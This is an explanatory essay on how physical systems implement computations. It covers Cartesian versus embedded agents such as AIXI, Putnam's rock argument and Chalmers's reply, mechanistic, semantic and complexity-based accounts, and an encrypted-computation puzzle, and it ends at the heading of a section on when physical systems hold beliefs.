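# Linking physical descriptions of agents to the computations they instantiate

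## What separates a physical description of an agent from a computational one?

An agent is a system that takes in observations and produces actions. Animals, people, thermostats and chess programs all fit this definition, some more loosely than others. Any agent in the physical world can be described in at least two ways, as matter obeying physical laws and as a program that turns observations into actions. Philosophers and computer scientists say that a physical process *implements* the computation it carries out, but they disagree about what implementation is. The topic belongs to the philosophy of mind and of computer science, and it also matters to the theory of rational agents, because an agent that is part of the world may need beliefs about which computations the world runs, including its own.

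### One robot, three descriptions

A small wheeled robot has a one-pixel camera and two motors. Ten times a second, the camera puts a voltage on a wire, near 5 volts in strong light and near 0 in weak light. A circuit drives the motors based on this voltage and the previous one, which a memory element has stored. If the present voltage is high, both wheels run forward. If it is low and the stored one is high, only the left wheel runs and the robot turns. If both voltages are low, both wheels run backward.

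This is a physical description, though a coarse one. A physicist could refine it down to the electrons in the silicon and the atoms in the tyres. Given the state of the robot and its surroundings at one moment, physical law fixes the later states, or at least their probabilities, so the physicist needs nothing more to work out where the robot will be in a minute.

A programmer would describe the same machine in three lines: go forward after a bright reading, turn after a bright reading followed by a dark one, and reverse after two dark readings in a row. This description doesn't mention volts or silicon, and it would fit a robot built from relays just as well.

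Someone watching the robot might say that it believes there is a wall ahead and is backing away from it. This description differs from the physical and computational ones because beliefs can be false. Suppose a passer-by's shadow falls on the camera for two readings and the robot reverses in an empty car park. The robot has made a mistake only if we describe it as having beliefs, since the transistors obeyed physical law and the program returned the correct output for two dark readings.

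The laws of physics have no terms for the program or the belief. Even reading voltages as logical values requires a convention. Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026), in *When does a control system compute?*, illustrate this with a switch, where "up" can stand for 0 and "down" for 1, and the reverse is equally valid. The choice changes which function a circuit computes. Suppose one gate in the robot outputs a high voltage only when both its inputs are low. If high stands for 1, the gate computes NOR, which is 1 only when both inputs are 0. If high stands for 0, the same gate with the same voltages computes NAND, which is 0 only when both inputs are 1.

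Mathematics defines computations abstractly, and it is unclear how a concrete object could perform one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* calls this the problem of computational implementation. It also warns that having a good computational model of a thing does not make the thing a computer. A program can simulate a river, for example, but it does not follow that the river computes anything.

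*When does a physical system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2013) offers one criterion for a successful link. In its account, a representation relation, which maps physical states to abstract ones, connects a physical computer to an abstract computation, and causation cannot connect the two. For the robot, the test compares two routes from the same starting point, when both voltages are low. On the physical route, the circuit runs and an observer translates the resulting motor voltages into "reverse". On the abstract route, the observer translates the starting voltages into "dark, dark" and applies the program, which also gives "reverse". If the two routes agree, within a tolerable error, over a sufficient range of starting states, the program faithfully describes the circuit.

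On this account, computing requires both a faithful description and something that uses the physical route to find out the result of the abstract one. The user need not be conscious or human. In their later paper on control systems, Horsman and colleagues treat the equipment under control as the user, and they conclude that all control systems compute to some degree. They include the centrifugal governor, a pair of spinning weights that regulates a steam engine, which other writers had used as an example of a device that does *not* compute. The robot is also a controller, so even for a machine this simple, deciding whether it computes requires a theory.

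### The links between the descriptions

Implementation links a physical state to a computation. An account of it has to explain why the voltages make it true that the robot runs the reversing program, rather than some other program or none. Some philosophers have argued that unless something restricts the permitted translations from physical states to computations, every sufficiently complex object implements every computation in a broad class.

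Identifying which program the robot runs does not establish the separate link from its physical states to beliefs. The same three-line program could drive a robot in a bright corridor, where darkness usually comes from a wall, and a robot in an orchard, where it usually comes from a tree's shade. One cannot tell from the program whether the two robots hold different beliefs, or any beliefs at all.

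Physical states must also be linked to the agent's observations and actions. The program has an observation called "dark", but the program doesn't specify where in the robot that observation takes place. It could be at the lens, in the sensor behind it, or at the pin where the wire meets the circuit. These usually agree. But if the wire frays, the lens can be in bright light while the pin sits at 0 volts. Then "the robot observed darkness" is true if the observation takes place at the pin and false if it takes place at the lens. A claim about which physical states correspond to which observations or actions is called a *bridge hypothesis*.

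An engineer can ask these questions from outside the robot, but a more capable robot could also have its own beliefs about the answers. It might believe that its camera is the one facing the door, or that the command "left" turns it left, and the second belief will be wrong if someone has crossed the motor leads. The correspondence the agent believes in can therefore differ from the one that holds. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the theory of agents, told Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* that an agent cannot work out from the laws of physics alone what its eyes will see when it turns its head. In the theory she developed with Alexander Appel, the agent searches a hypothetical world for the places where its own source code runs.

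### Histories, policies and the simplicity prior

Theories of agents describe the computational side in terms of histories and policies. A *history* is the record of actions and observations so far. After two cycles, the robot's history might be "forward, bright, forward, dark". A *policy* is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history (*Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, 2011). For this history, the robot's policy returns "turn".

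With three actions and two readings, each cycle can go six ways, so covering every possible history for the robot's first three actions requires 1 + 6 + 36 = 43 entries. There are 3⁴³ ways to fill in those entries, about 3 × 10²⁰. Some entries are for histories that the robot will never produce, such as one in which it reversed after a bright reading.

*Source code* is the text of a program that computes the policy. Many programs compute the same policy, including the three-line rule and an enormous lookup table. The claim that a circuit runs a particular program is therefore stronger than the claim that it follows a particular policy.

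A learning agent also needs initial beliefs about its surroundings. The *simplicity prior* assigns a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ to a hypothesis whose shortest description is *n* bits long. Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses about its readings. Under the noise hypothesis, which is 10 bits long, each reading is equally likely to be bright or dark. Under the alternation hypothesis, which is 14 bits long, the readings always alternate, starting with bright. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/16,384, so the noise hypothesis starts with 16 times the weight of the alternation hypothesis.

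Now four readings arrive, alternating and starting with bright. The alternation hypothesis gave this sequence a probability of 1, and the noise hypothesis gave it 1/16. Multiplying each hypothesis's weight by its probability leaves both at 1/16,384, so they are equally likely. After eight alternating readings, the odds are 16 to 1 for alternation, the reverse of the starting odds. Each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's weight, so the hypothesis must give the readings twice the probability to make up for it.

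The bit counts depend on the language used to write the hypotheses. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) note in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* that switching to another universal language changes description lengths by at most a constant, which doesn't depend on what is being described. This constant hardly matters for long hypotheses, but it could easily make a 14-bit hypothesis shorter than a 10-bit one.

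### The Cartesian agent

Most formal work on agents avoids the problem of linking the descriptions by starting with a boundary already in place. On one side is the agent, on the other the environment, and only actions and observations cross. This is the *Cartesian* model, after Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances. Its standard ideal is AIXI, an agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line, which is easier to follow in two steps. The first step gives a weight *W* to any complete history *h*, from the first cycle to the last:

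$$W(h) = \sum_{q \text{ reproduces } h} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Each *q* is a program that could be the environment, and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. A universal machine, one that can run any program, runs *q* on the agent's actions *a*, and *q* reproduces the history if it returns exactly the observations *o* and numerical rewards *r* that the history contains. *W* adds up the simplicity weights of all such programs. A program that has made a wrong prediction drops out. The second step picks the action for the present cycle *k*:

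$$a_k^{*} = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{x_k}\;\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{x_{k+1}}\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{x_m}\Big(\sum_{t=k}^{m} r_t\Big)\,W(h)$$

Here *x* is the observation and reward that the environment returns in one cycle, and *h* is the past history followed by the actions, observations and rewards under consideration. The bracket contains the total reward from cycle *k* to the final cycle *m*. The alternating maxima and sums represent planning, in which AIXI averages over what the environment might do and picks the best action at each of its turns.

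According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is ideal in the sense that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, though another agent may do better in a particular environment. AIXI's main drawback, according to the same work, is that it is not computable.

The definition treats *o* and *a* as symbols. It has no term for a camera, a wire or a processor, and it doesn't specify which physical events count as observations. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI "brain", whose observations include camera images and whose actions include signals to the limb motors. In that example, the engineers who wire the robot link these signals to the symbols, and the theory takes the link as given. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist"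 because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. They compare it to a person playing a video game who watches the screen and presses buttons without supposing that the game is simulating him.

### The embedded agent

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) develop the same comparison with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold the entire game in his head. He never has to think about himself, since he is not in the game. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. Her choice of action is a fact about that world, and she takes only one action, so it is unclear what it means for that action to be better than the others.

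An *embedded agent*, in Demski and Garrabrant's sense, has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about itself and improve itself, and is made of parts like those of its surroundings. These properties are related. For example, an environment much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which makes it unclear where the agent's outputs are. AIXI does not fit this description. It considers only computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains it.

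Agents can be embedded to different degrees. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) describes an intermediate case, a simulated agent that must acquire some resource to keep its eyesight sharp. The wheeled robot is more embedded. A weak battery may lower its camera's voltage until bright light registers as dark, and a hard enough knock can change its circuit and therefore its policy.

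Lewandowski and colleagues describe fully embedded agents in a world simple enough for exact statements. One of their examples is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. That rule is the entire physics, and it does not refer to agents. An agent in this world is a finite collection of cells, some of which serve as input, some as output, and the rest as internal state. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that when the input cells are exactly the outside cells that affect the internal ones over a given number of steps, the collection is equivalent to a policy with memory acting on a partially observed environment. The Cartesian picture then correctly summarizes something that happens on the grid. However, the theorem assumes the division into input, output and internal cells, which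 the grid's rule does not specify.

Other theories keep the symbols for observations and actions but include the agent's policy in the world it models. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, give the agent beliefs about whole "universes", each of which contains the agent itself, so that it predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. Simpler universes get more weight, as in AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct version, which applies a universal simplicity prior to the joint sequence of actions and percepts. They find that it can fail even when the environment just repeats each action back as the next percept, because for some uncomputable sequences of actions the agent's predictions never settle on the right answer. Whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence itself is an open question, and a standard rescaling of the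 probabilities removes the failure for deterministic environments. In both theories, the history is still a list of percepts and actions, and an engineer still has to decide which voltages count as which.

The link matters for prediction because the robot can't use a physical theory to predict its next reading until something specifies which physical events are its readings. It matters for choice because the robot needs to know what in the world varies with its decision, which may include the behavior of a second robot with the same circuit. It matters for preference because a goal about the robot's inputs, such as receiving bright readings, can be met without meeting a goal about the world, such as staying clear of walls. This can happen when someone shines a torch into the lens.

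## Does every physical object run every program?

The wheeled robot seems to run its three-line program, but the pavement under it doesn't seem to run any program. An account of implementation should explain this difference. The simplest account implies there is no difference, and most later accounts are attempts to restore it.

### The simple mapping account

The philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed the simplest account in the 1960s, and Peter Godfrey-Smith later named it the *simple mapping account*. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a physical system implements a computation if there is a mapping from the system's physical states to the computation's states under which the transitions match. If the computation goes from state A to state B, then whenever the system is in a physical state that maps to A, it next enters one that maps to B. A voltage can take a continuum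 of values and most programs have finitely many states, so the mapping usually sends a group of physical states to one computational state. In the robot, every voltage near 5 maps to "bright".

The robot meets both conditions, but so does a rock in the morning sun. In the encyclopedia's example, the rock warms from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we map T and T+2 to 0, and T+1 and T+3 to 1, the rock goes through 0, 1, 0, 1, the same sequence a NOT gate produces when its output feeds back into its input.

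### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

In 1988 Putnam turned this kind of example into a general argument against his own earlier view. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the argument in detail. The argument concerns finite-state automata, which are machines with a finite number of states and a rule that gives the next state. In the basic version, the machines have no inputs or outputs.

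The construction starts from the rock's *maximal state*, a complete specification of its physical condition at one moment. Putnam held that the rock is never in the same maximal state twice, because radiation from natural clocks reaches it all the time. We group the maximal states that the rock passes through from 12:00 to 12:06 by minute, which gives six regions, s₁ to s₆, that do not overlap (Putnam used seven minutes). In six steps, an automaton that alternates between A and B goes through A, B, A, B, A, B. We define the physical state *a* as "in s₁, s₃ or s₅" and *b* as "in s₂, s₄ or s₆", and map *a* to A and *b* to B.

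| Minute starting at | Region of the rock's states | Alternating automaton | Automaton that stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s₁ | A | P |
| 12:01 | s₂ | B | Q |
| 12:02 | s₃ | A | R |
| 12:03 | s₄ | B | R |
| 12:04 | s₅ | A | R |
| 12:05 | s₆ | B | R |

Until the period ends, the rock always goes from *a* to *b* and from *b* to *a*, so the transitions match. The last column maps the same six minutes to a run of a different automaton, which goes from P to Q to R and then stays in R. The physical state for R is "in s₃, s₄, s₅ or s₆". A chess program that plays against itself would need a longer table, but we could still work out its states in order and list them in a column.

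John Searle argued for a similar conclusion in 1990, with less detail. He said that under the right interpretation, the wall behind him implements WordStar, a word processor. He concluded that a computation exists only relative to an observer who interprets the object. Putnam was arguing against the theory that having a mind consists in running the right program. If implementing some automaton is sufficient for having a mind, and a rock implements every automaton, then the rock has a mind. The argument also threatens any theory in which agents have beliefs about which computations the world runs, because the world would run all of them.

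Chalmers does not rely on the objection that "in s₁, s₃ or s₅" isn't a real state, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support it. Godfrey-Smith, according to the encyclopedia, does draw one, and requires the physical states that map to one computational state to resemble each other. This is not enough for a rock that barely changes in six minutes, because its state at 12:00 is very similar to its states at both 12:01 and 12:02. States within a group would have to resemble each other more than they resemble states outside it.

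### Counterfactuals, clocks and dials

Chalmers accepts that the rock goes through the sequence in the table but denies that this is enough for implementation. A program's transition from A to B is a rule, so a system that implements the program must go from *a* to *b* however it came to be in *a*, not just on the occasions when it actually was in *a*. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:02, the rock would have gone from s₂ to some state outside s₃, and the mapping assigns nothing to that state. The robot's circuit, by contrast, turns the robot whenever a dark reading follows a bright one, regardless of the weather.

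Putnam tried to show that being in *a* causes the rock to enter *b*. He argued that someone who knew the rock's state and the conditions at its boundary could calculate what it would do next. Chalmers replies that the calculation also uses the boundary conditions during the following minute. Once those are fixed, no outside influence can vary, so it is unsurprising that the next state is fixed too.

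The rock also has nothing corresponding to the parts of a program that a particular run doesn't use. If the robot never gets two dark readings in a row one morning, it never reverses, but reversing is still part of its program. A mapping built from that morning's record would match no physical state to the reversing rule. In Chalmers's terms, Putnam's rock matches a *trace* of the automaton, the list of states from one run, and many different automata can produce the same trace.

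Putnam's general objection to counterfactuals is that they depend on a vague notion of similarity between possible worlds. Chalmers's version avoids this problem because, like a law of nature, it covers all, or perhaps most, situations in which the system is in state *a*, not just the one in the world most similar to ours.

One might expect this requirement to settle the matter, but Chalmers shows that a very simple object can meet it. The object needs two parts. One is a *clock*, which goes through a sequence of distinct states regardless of its surroundings. The other is a *dial*, which stays in whatever position it is put in. A mark scratched on a rock can serve as a dial. Suppose an automaton has four states and the rules A→B, B→A, C→D and D→B. If it starts in A, it never reaches C or D, which is why Putnam's rock has no states for them. With a clock and a dial, we can label the physical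 states like this:

| Dial position | Clock reads 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | A | B | A |
| 2 | C | D | B | A | B |

The dial is at position 1, so the object goes through A, B, A, B, A. If someone had set the dial to 2, the object would have gone through C, D, B, A, B. Every rule of the automaton now holds reliably, including the ones that this run doesn't use. With enough dial positions and a clock that never repeats, the same procedure works for every automaton without inputs. Requiring the rules to hold counterfactually therefore excludes Putnam's rock, but it doesn't exclude an object with such a clock and dial.

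Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind, because each of their states has only one possible successor. Inputs allow a program to branch. A clock's states don't depend on inputs, so it can't implement a program whose next state does. For automata with inputs and outputs, Putnam made the weaker claim that any system with the right outputs for its inputs implements every automaton with that same pattern of behavior. He did not claim that a rock implements such automata.

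Here too, Chalmers finds that counterfactuals exclude Putnam's own construction, but that the problem returns if we add an *input memory*. This is a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, such as a tape that records them all. Each state of the tape fixes which inputs the automaton would have received so far, and hence which state it would now be in, so we can label the tape's state with that state of the automaton. Suppose one device outputs 0 whatever it receives, while another does a long calculation to find out whether its input is a prime number and then outputs 0 in either case. If we attach a tape and a dial to the first device, it implements the second, although nothing in it tests for primes. Chalmers calls this result counterintuitive. He also points out that it would make any two people who behave alike mentally alike, as long as they carry a video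 camera and a dial.

### States with parts

Chalmers attributes the problem to the formalism, in which an automaton's state is a single label with no internal structure. But the states of computers and brains have parts that affect one another. He therefore introduces *combinatorial state automata*, whose states are lists of components, like the cells of a computer's memory. The rules specify how each component's next value depends on the current values of the components and the inputs. To implement such an automaton, a system must have a separate physical region for each component, and the transitions must hold for every combination of component values.

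Suppose an automaton has two cells that swap values at each step, and we try to implement it with two tapes that each record the inputs. We could combine the left tape from one possible run with the right tape from another. The left cell's next value should then depend on the right cell's value, but the left tape continues as before because it receives nothing from the right tape. No labelling of the left tape's states can therefore be correct for all such combinations. A pair of memory cells with crossed wires does have a labelling that is correct for every combination of their states.

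A system can still qualify trivially if each of its parts records the whole previous state of every part. With three components, each record roughly triples in length at every step. After 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length, and it would soon outgrow the known universe. Chalmers is satisfied that no realistic object would qualify this way, but he still thinks that such a system shouldn't count as an implementation, even as a logical possibility. He suggests requiring that a uniform causal mechanism underlie each transition, or that the states be causally relevant, but leaves the details open.

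Chalmers's account may also be too strict. Computers with virtual memory move values around, so no fixed region corresponds to a given value. But if we drop the requirement of separate regions altogether, any system that implements the automaton with unstructured states also implements the one with structured states, and the account loses its extra protection against trivial implementations. Chalmers suggests that a machine with virtual memory implements a more complicated automaton with fixed regions, and that a purely mathematical relation connects that automaton to the original one.

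Other critics deny that counterfactuals should matter at all. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, makes a weaker claim than Putnam's, that every open system implements the trace of a program over a finite period. If a program's trace is enough for a mind, this claim is as serious a problem as Putnam's. Tim Maudlin had raised a related problem in 1989, which Chalmers mentions. Suppose we block a connection in an inactive part of a system. Some counterfactuals about the system become false, but it is hard to believe that its conscious experience changes.

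These objections have more force against theories of consciousness than against accounts of implementation. If we cut the robot's reversing wire on a morning when it never needs to reverse, it moves exactly as it would have with the wire intact. But it no longer runs the same program, because it wouldn't reverse if it reached a wall. Someone who thinks that experience depends only on what actually happens can accept this and conclude that experience doesn't depend on which program is running.

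### Causes, functions and information

Several philosophers, including Chalmers, describe the missing requirement as causation. On this account, the physical state that maps to A must cause the system to enter the state that maps to B. The encyclopedia's rock fails because the sun, not the rock's being at temperature T, causes it to reach T+1. In the evening, the same rock at the same temperature would cool down. A clock passes because each position of its gears causes the next. Without Chalmers's further requirement of separate components, the causal account excludes little more than the counterfactual one.

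The causal account also implies that everything computes something. Every object implements a one-state automaton, and most implement some two-state automata. Chalmers accepts this and does not find it troubling, because only a small fraction of objects implement any given complex automaton. Critics reply that if hurricanes compute in the same sense as laptops, calling the brain a computer explains very little. Defenders answer that the explanation comes from the particular program a system runs, not from the fact that it computes.

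Gualtiero Piccinini's *mechanistic account* defines a computing system as a mechanism whose parts have functions, as the heart has the function of pumping blood. One of the system's functions must be to process its internal states according to a rule that doesn't depend on what the states are made of. The parts of a hurricane or a rock have no functions, so on this account neither one computes. A clock has the function of keeping time, but nothing about it gives it the function of going through C, D, B, A.

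The mechanistic account also allows for mistakes, because it appeals to functions. Suppose a gate in the robot sticks, and the robot drives forward after two dark readings. On the causal account, the circuit now implements a different program without error, whereas on the mechanistic account it fails to compute what it should. The mechanistic verdict seems right for a robot with a blueprint, but it is less clear what would determine what a machine should compute if it came together by accident. According to the encyclopedia, the mechanistic account excludes Putnam's rock only if functions are objective, because otherwise an observer could assign functions as freely as Searle assigned WordStar to his wall.

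Neal Anderson and Piccinini propose a different restriction in *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), which the encyclopedia summarizes. They require physical states for every value of every variable in the computation, and physical transitions that match the computation's. Most importantly, if a physical state maps to computational state A, knowing the exact physical state must tell us no more and no less about the course of the computation than knowing that the system is in A. They call this a *robust* mapping.

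Putnam's rock fails this condition. If we know that the rock is in s₃, we know that the automaton is in its third step, but if we know only that the automaton is in state A, it could be in its first, third or fifth. The clock and dial fail for the same reason, since the clock's reading gives the step, and so do Chalmers's giant recorder and the tape, which contains the entire history of inputs. The condition therefore excludes the cases that Chalmers left open. Taken strictly, it might exclude too much, because a real chip's temperature can carry traces of its earlier steps. Whether the chip passes depends on which physical variables we include.

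### Representation and use

Another group, the *semantic accounts*, restricts computation to states that represent something. Jerry Fodor summarized the idea as "no computation without representation", and Oron Shagrir is one of its recent defenders. On these accounts, the robot computes because its voltages represent light and dark, whereas the regions s₁ to s₆ represent nothing.

The semantic account is only as restrictive as its theory of representation. If a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with, then temperatures and tree rings represent things too, and computation is once again very common. If an observer may choose what a state represents, then Searle's wall once again counts as running a program. The account also has a problem with the mathematical theory of computation, which defines programs without saying what their symbols stand for. Supporters disagree about the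 two robots, whose dark readings come from walls in the corridor and from shade in the orchard. Some say the robots are in different computational states because their symbols refer to different things, and others say physically identical robots must be in the same computational states.

In the *abstraction/representation theory* of Horsman and colleagues, computation requires a user as well as a faithful description. Suppose six friends want to split a £50 bill. One of them turns this into the problem 50/6, encodes it by pressing keys on a phone, lets the phone's circuits run, and decodes the display. The user needs a theory of the device that is already well tested in order to rely on it for answers they don't have yet.

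No one can use Putnam's rock like this. We can't put the rock into state A at noon, because we don't know which physical states map to A until the six minutes are over and we have filled in the table. We can't learn anything about the automaton from the rock either. Horsman and colleagues would also deny that a cat solves an equation when it walks across a keyboard and happens to type the right program, since the cat can't encode or decode equations.

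The theory implies that the same physical process can be a computation on one occasion and not on another. Horsman and colleagues accept this but insist that the distinction is still objective, because the presence of an encoder and a decoder is a matter of fact. They compare a computer without a decoder to Egyptian hieroglyphs in the centuries when nobody could read them. The inscriptions had the potential to communicate something, but they didn't until scholars deciphered them. On this view, an agent that wanted to know which computations the world runs would have to look for users as well as circuits.

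### Mappings that do the work themselves

Whoever fills in Putnam's table has to work out the computation first, a flaw that doesn't depend on functions or users. If the automaton factors 1591 and the entry for the last minute is "43 × 37", the person who filled in the column found those factors, not the rock. According to the encyclopedia, Jack Copeland argued similarly in 1996 that Putnam's mappings are illegitimate because someone constructs them after the computation is already given.

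The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives the objection a mathematical form in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). He considers a waterfall with *n* possible initial states, each of which the laws of physics take to a different final state. If we may label the states as we like, the waterfall carries out any rearrangement of the numbers from 1 to *n*. We number the initial states from 1 to *n*, then label the final state that state *i* leads to with the number the rearrangement assigns to *i*. One such rearrangement could describe how to play chess.

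But to get chess moves from the waterfall, we would need an efficient procedure that turns a chess position into an initial state of the water, and another that turns the final state into a move. Aaronson thinks it overwhelmingly likely that any such procedure would just solve the chess problem itself. He conjectures that for any chess program that uses a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't, with similar time and memory requirements. This is unproven, and a proof would need a precise description of the physics of waterfalls. If it is true, the waterfall's irrelevance to chess doesn't depend on any observer.

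Computer scientists also have to decide how weak a translation must be. To show that one problem is at least as hard as another, they translate the second problem into the first. This shows nothing if the translation is powerful enough to solve the second problem by itself. For example, if we want to find the hardest problems among those that a computer can solve in *polynomial time* (in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length), we can't allow every polynomial-time translation. Each problem in the class would then count as the hardest, because the translation could solve any other problem in the class without using it. The usual solution is to permit only translations that use very little memory. Aaronson similarly argues that a claim that a waterfall's behavior is equivalent to a game of chess has content only if a translator too weak to play chess can exhibit the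 equivalence.

A recent formal definition of physical computing includes limits of this kind. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, treat the physical system and the computation as two dynamical systems. The function *f* gives the physical state at a later time *t*′ from the state at time *t*, and *g* does the same for the computation. An encoding φ assigns to each computational state *y* a set of physical states, and the sets for different computational states don't overlap. The physical system *emulates* the computation if, for every *y* and every pair of times,

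$$f(t,t',\varphi(y)) \subseteq \varphi(g(t,t',y))$$

The definition requires that any physical state encoding *y* evolve into one that encodes the state the computation would reach from *y*. Since this must hold for every *y*, the definition covers runs that never happen. One of Wolpert and Korbel's examples is a computer made of frictionless billiard balls, in which a ball's presence or absence at a certain place encodes a 1 or a 0. The definition excludes some fluid flows that other authors call universal computers, because these flows enter a certain region exactly when a program halts but have no physical states that correspond to the program's intermediate steps.

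The definition alone does not exclude an endless clock. If its odd readings encode A and its even readings encode B, the clock emulates the alternating automaton. Wolpert and Korbel therefore discuss a further constraint, that the encoding and decoding must not do any substantial computation themselves. In an extreme case, the encoding could put the answer into the initial state, and the physical system would not have to change at all. They propose that both the encoding and the decoding should be computable in polynomial time. This also has a practical reason, since we otherwise couldn't load the input or read the output in a reasonable time.

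Aaronson's lesson shows that this limit is too generous for most everyday programs. Addition, sorting and the robot's three rules all take polynomial time, so a polynomial-time decoder could do all the computation itself, with no contribution from the rock. Excluding the rock would require limiting the decoder to less computation than the program needs. Wolpert and Korbel see that the limit may also be too strict. If a computation takes more than polynomial time, one might want to allow the translations to take more as well, and they suggest ways to relax the limit.

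Wolpert and Korbel also show that many systems can perform infinitely many computations, depending on the decoding. Their conclusion sounds like Putnam's, but their argument is much less worrying. It concerns universal computers, which take a program and its data as input. If we consider only the starting states that contain a particular program, the machine implements that program, so a laptop can run any program, but only if someone loads it.

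### A computation that nobody can decode

A harder case for complexity limits is a program that really is running but whose translation is secret. This is possible with *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting them. Whoever holds the key can decrypt the result.

In a toy version, the secret key is 101. The keyholder encrypts a 1 by adding a small odd number to a multiple of 101, for example 7 × 101 + 7 = 714, and encrypts a 0 by adding a small even number, for example 4 × 101 + 4 = 408. A computer without the key can add the two encrypted numbers to get 1,122. The keyholder divides this by 101 and gets a remainder of 11, which is odd and stands for 1. This is correct for XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1. Multiplying the encrypted numbers gives 291,312, which leaves a remainder of 28. That is even and stands for 0, which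 is correct for AND. These two operations and a constant 1 are enough to build any logic circuit. The remainders grow as the computer works, so practical schemes need an extra step to keep them small.

A wrong key usually gives nonsense. With 103 as the key, 714 decodes to 0 and 408 decodes to 1, so their sum, 1,122, should decode to the XOR of those bits, which is 1. It decodes to 0 instead. A wrong key can pass one such check by luck, but it's unlikely to pass thousands in a row. In the rock's table, by contrast, any column of labels is as good as any other.

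Jessica Taylor (jessicata, 2025) discusses this case in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* and credits the original thought experiment to Aaronson. Suppose a computer runs a conscious mind in encrypted form, with the key nearby. Taylor sees the encryption as another layer of software and concludes that the mind is still conscious. Now suppose someone moves the key away, one centimeter at a time, until it is a light-year from the computer. It would be strange if any single centimeter ended the mind's consciousness. Suppose they then destroy the key. If this ended the mind's consciousness, an event a light-year away would have changed the mind without any signal reaching it. Taylor therefore concludes that the encrypted mind is conscious even if no key exists.

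In that case, even someone who knew the complete physical state of the universe couldn't work out in any reasonable amount of time what the mind believes. This conclusion assumes, among other things, that digital computers can be conscious and that no feasible physical process can break the encryption. The second assumption is widely believed to hold for some current schemes, but nobody has proved it. *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated* (2020) starts from a simplified version of the same kind of encryption and concludes instead that no algorithm can generate experiences indistinguishable from those of a particular person.

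The puzzle about implementation arises even without consciousness. Adele Lopez, a commenter on Taylor's post, proposes replacing the mind with a simulated robot that has sensors and simple reasoning. Lopez suggests that the complexity of the mapping, meaning the length of its shortest description, rules out far-fetched interpretations.

However, description length alone doesn't distinguish the encrypted program from the rock. Putnam's mapping has a short description for any object that contains a clock: "read the clock, run the program for that many steps, and use the resulting state as the label". This is hardly longer than the program itself, but it is slow because it runs the whole program. Storing all the labels in a table would make it faster, but then the description would grow with every step. The mapping for the encrypted program is both short and fast, although its key is difficult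 to find. It consists of the key and a decryption procedure, and neither has to grow as the run gets longer.

Complexity limits can therefore apply either to using a mapping once we have it or to finding it. If they apply to using it, the encrypted program meets the limit even when no copy of the key survives, because the number that would decrypt the data still exists mathematically. Wolpert and Korbel's limit is of this kind, since a machine with the right key built in can decode quickly. If the limits apply to finding the mapping, the encrypted program fails to meet them once the key is gone, although the computer does exactly what it did before. The first kind of limit fits better with the idea that implementation is a fact about the computer, and the second with the idea that an observer should be able to find out what a computer is doing.

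### What the accounts rule out and leave open

The table applies each account to a long program with many interacting parts. The accounts differ most on the clock with a dial and on the encrypted program after someone has destroyed the key.

| Account | Putnam's rock | Clock with a dial | Encrypted program, no key | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple mapping | Implements it | Implements it | Implements it | Whether any mapping is better than another |
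| Counterfactual or causal, without structure | Excluded | Implements it if the program has no inputs | Implements it | How to exclude clocks and input memories |
| Chalmers's structured states | Excluded | Excluded | Implements it | Giant recorders; values that move around in memory |
| Robust mapping | Excluded | Excluded | Unclear, since the encrypted data may carry traces of earlier steps | Which physical variables to include |
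| Mechanistic | Excluded | Excluded | Depends on whether running the hidden program is still the machine's function | What gives a part its function |
| Semantic | Excluded | Excluded | Depends on whether the encrypted data still represent anything | What representation is |
| Abstraction/representation | Excluded | Excluded | Only potentially a computation | What counts as a user |
| Complexity limits | Excluded if the decoder is weaker than the program | Same as for the rock | Depends on whether the limit covers the search for the key | How weak the decoder must be |

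Every restriction in the table excludes the rock, so Putnam's conclusion depends on allowing any mapping. Chalmers's structured states seem the best starting point for a theory of which programs physical objects run, because they refer only to physical parts and what those parts would do. But they still wrongly count some systems as running a program, so the theory also needs something like the robustness condition or a limit on the decoder.

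Even then, a system will usually implement more than one program. A laptop runs several at once, the robot's circuit can be described in more or less detail, and a single gate can compute two different functions depending on how its voltages are read. This causes no problems for an engineer, but an agent that has to form beliefs about computations from a physical hypothesis needs a rule that determines all the programs that would be instantiated if the hypothesis were true. The bridge transform of infra-Bayesian physicalism is one proposal for such a rule.

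## When can a physical system be said to hold beliefs?

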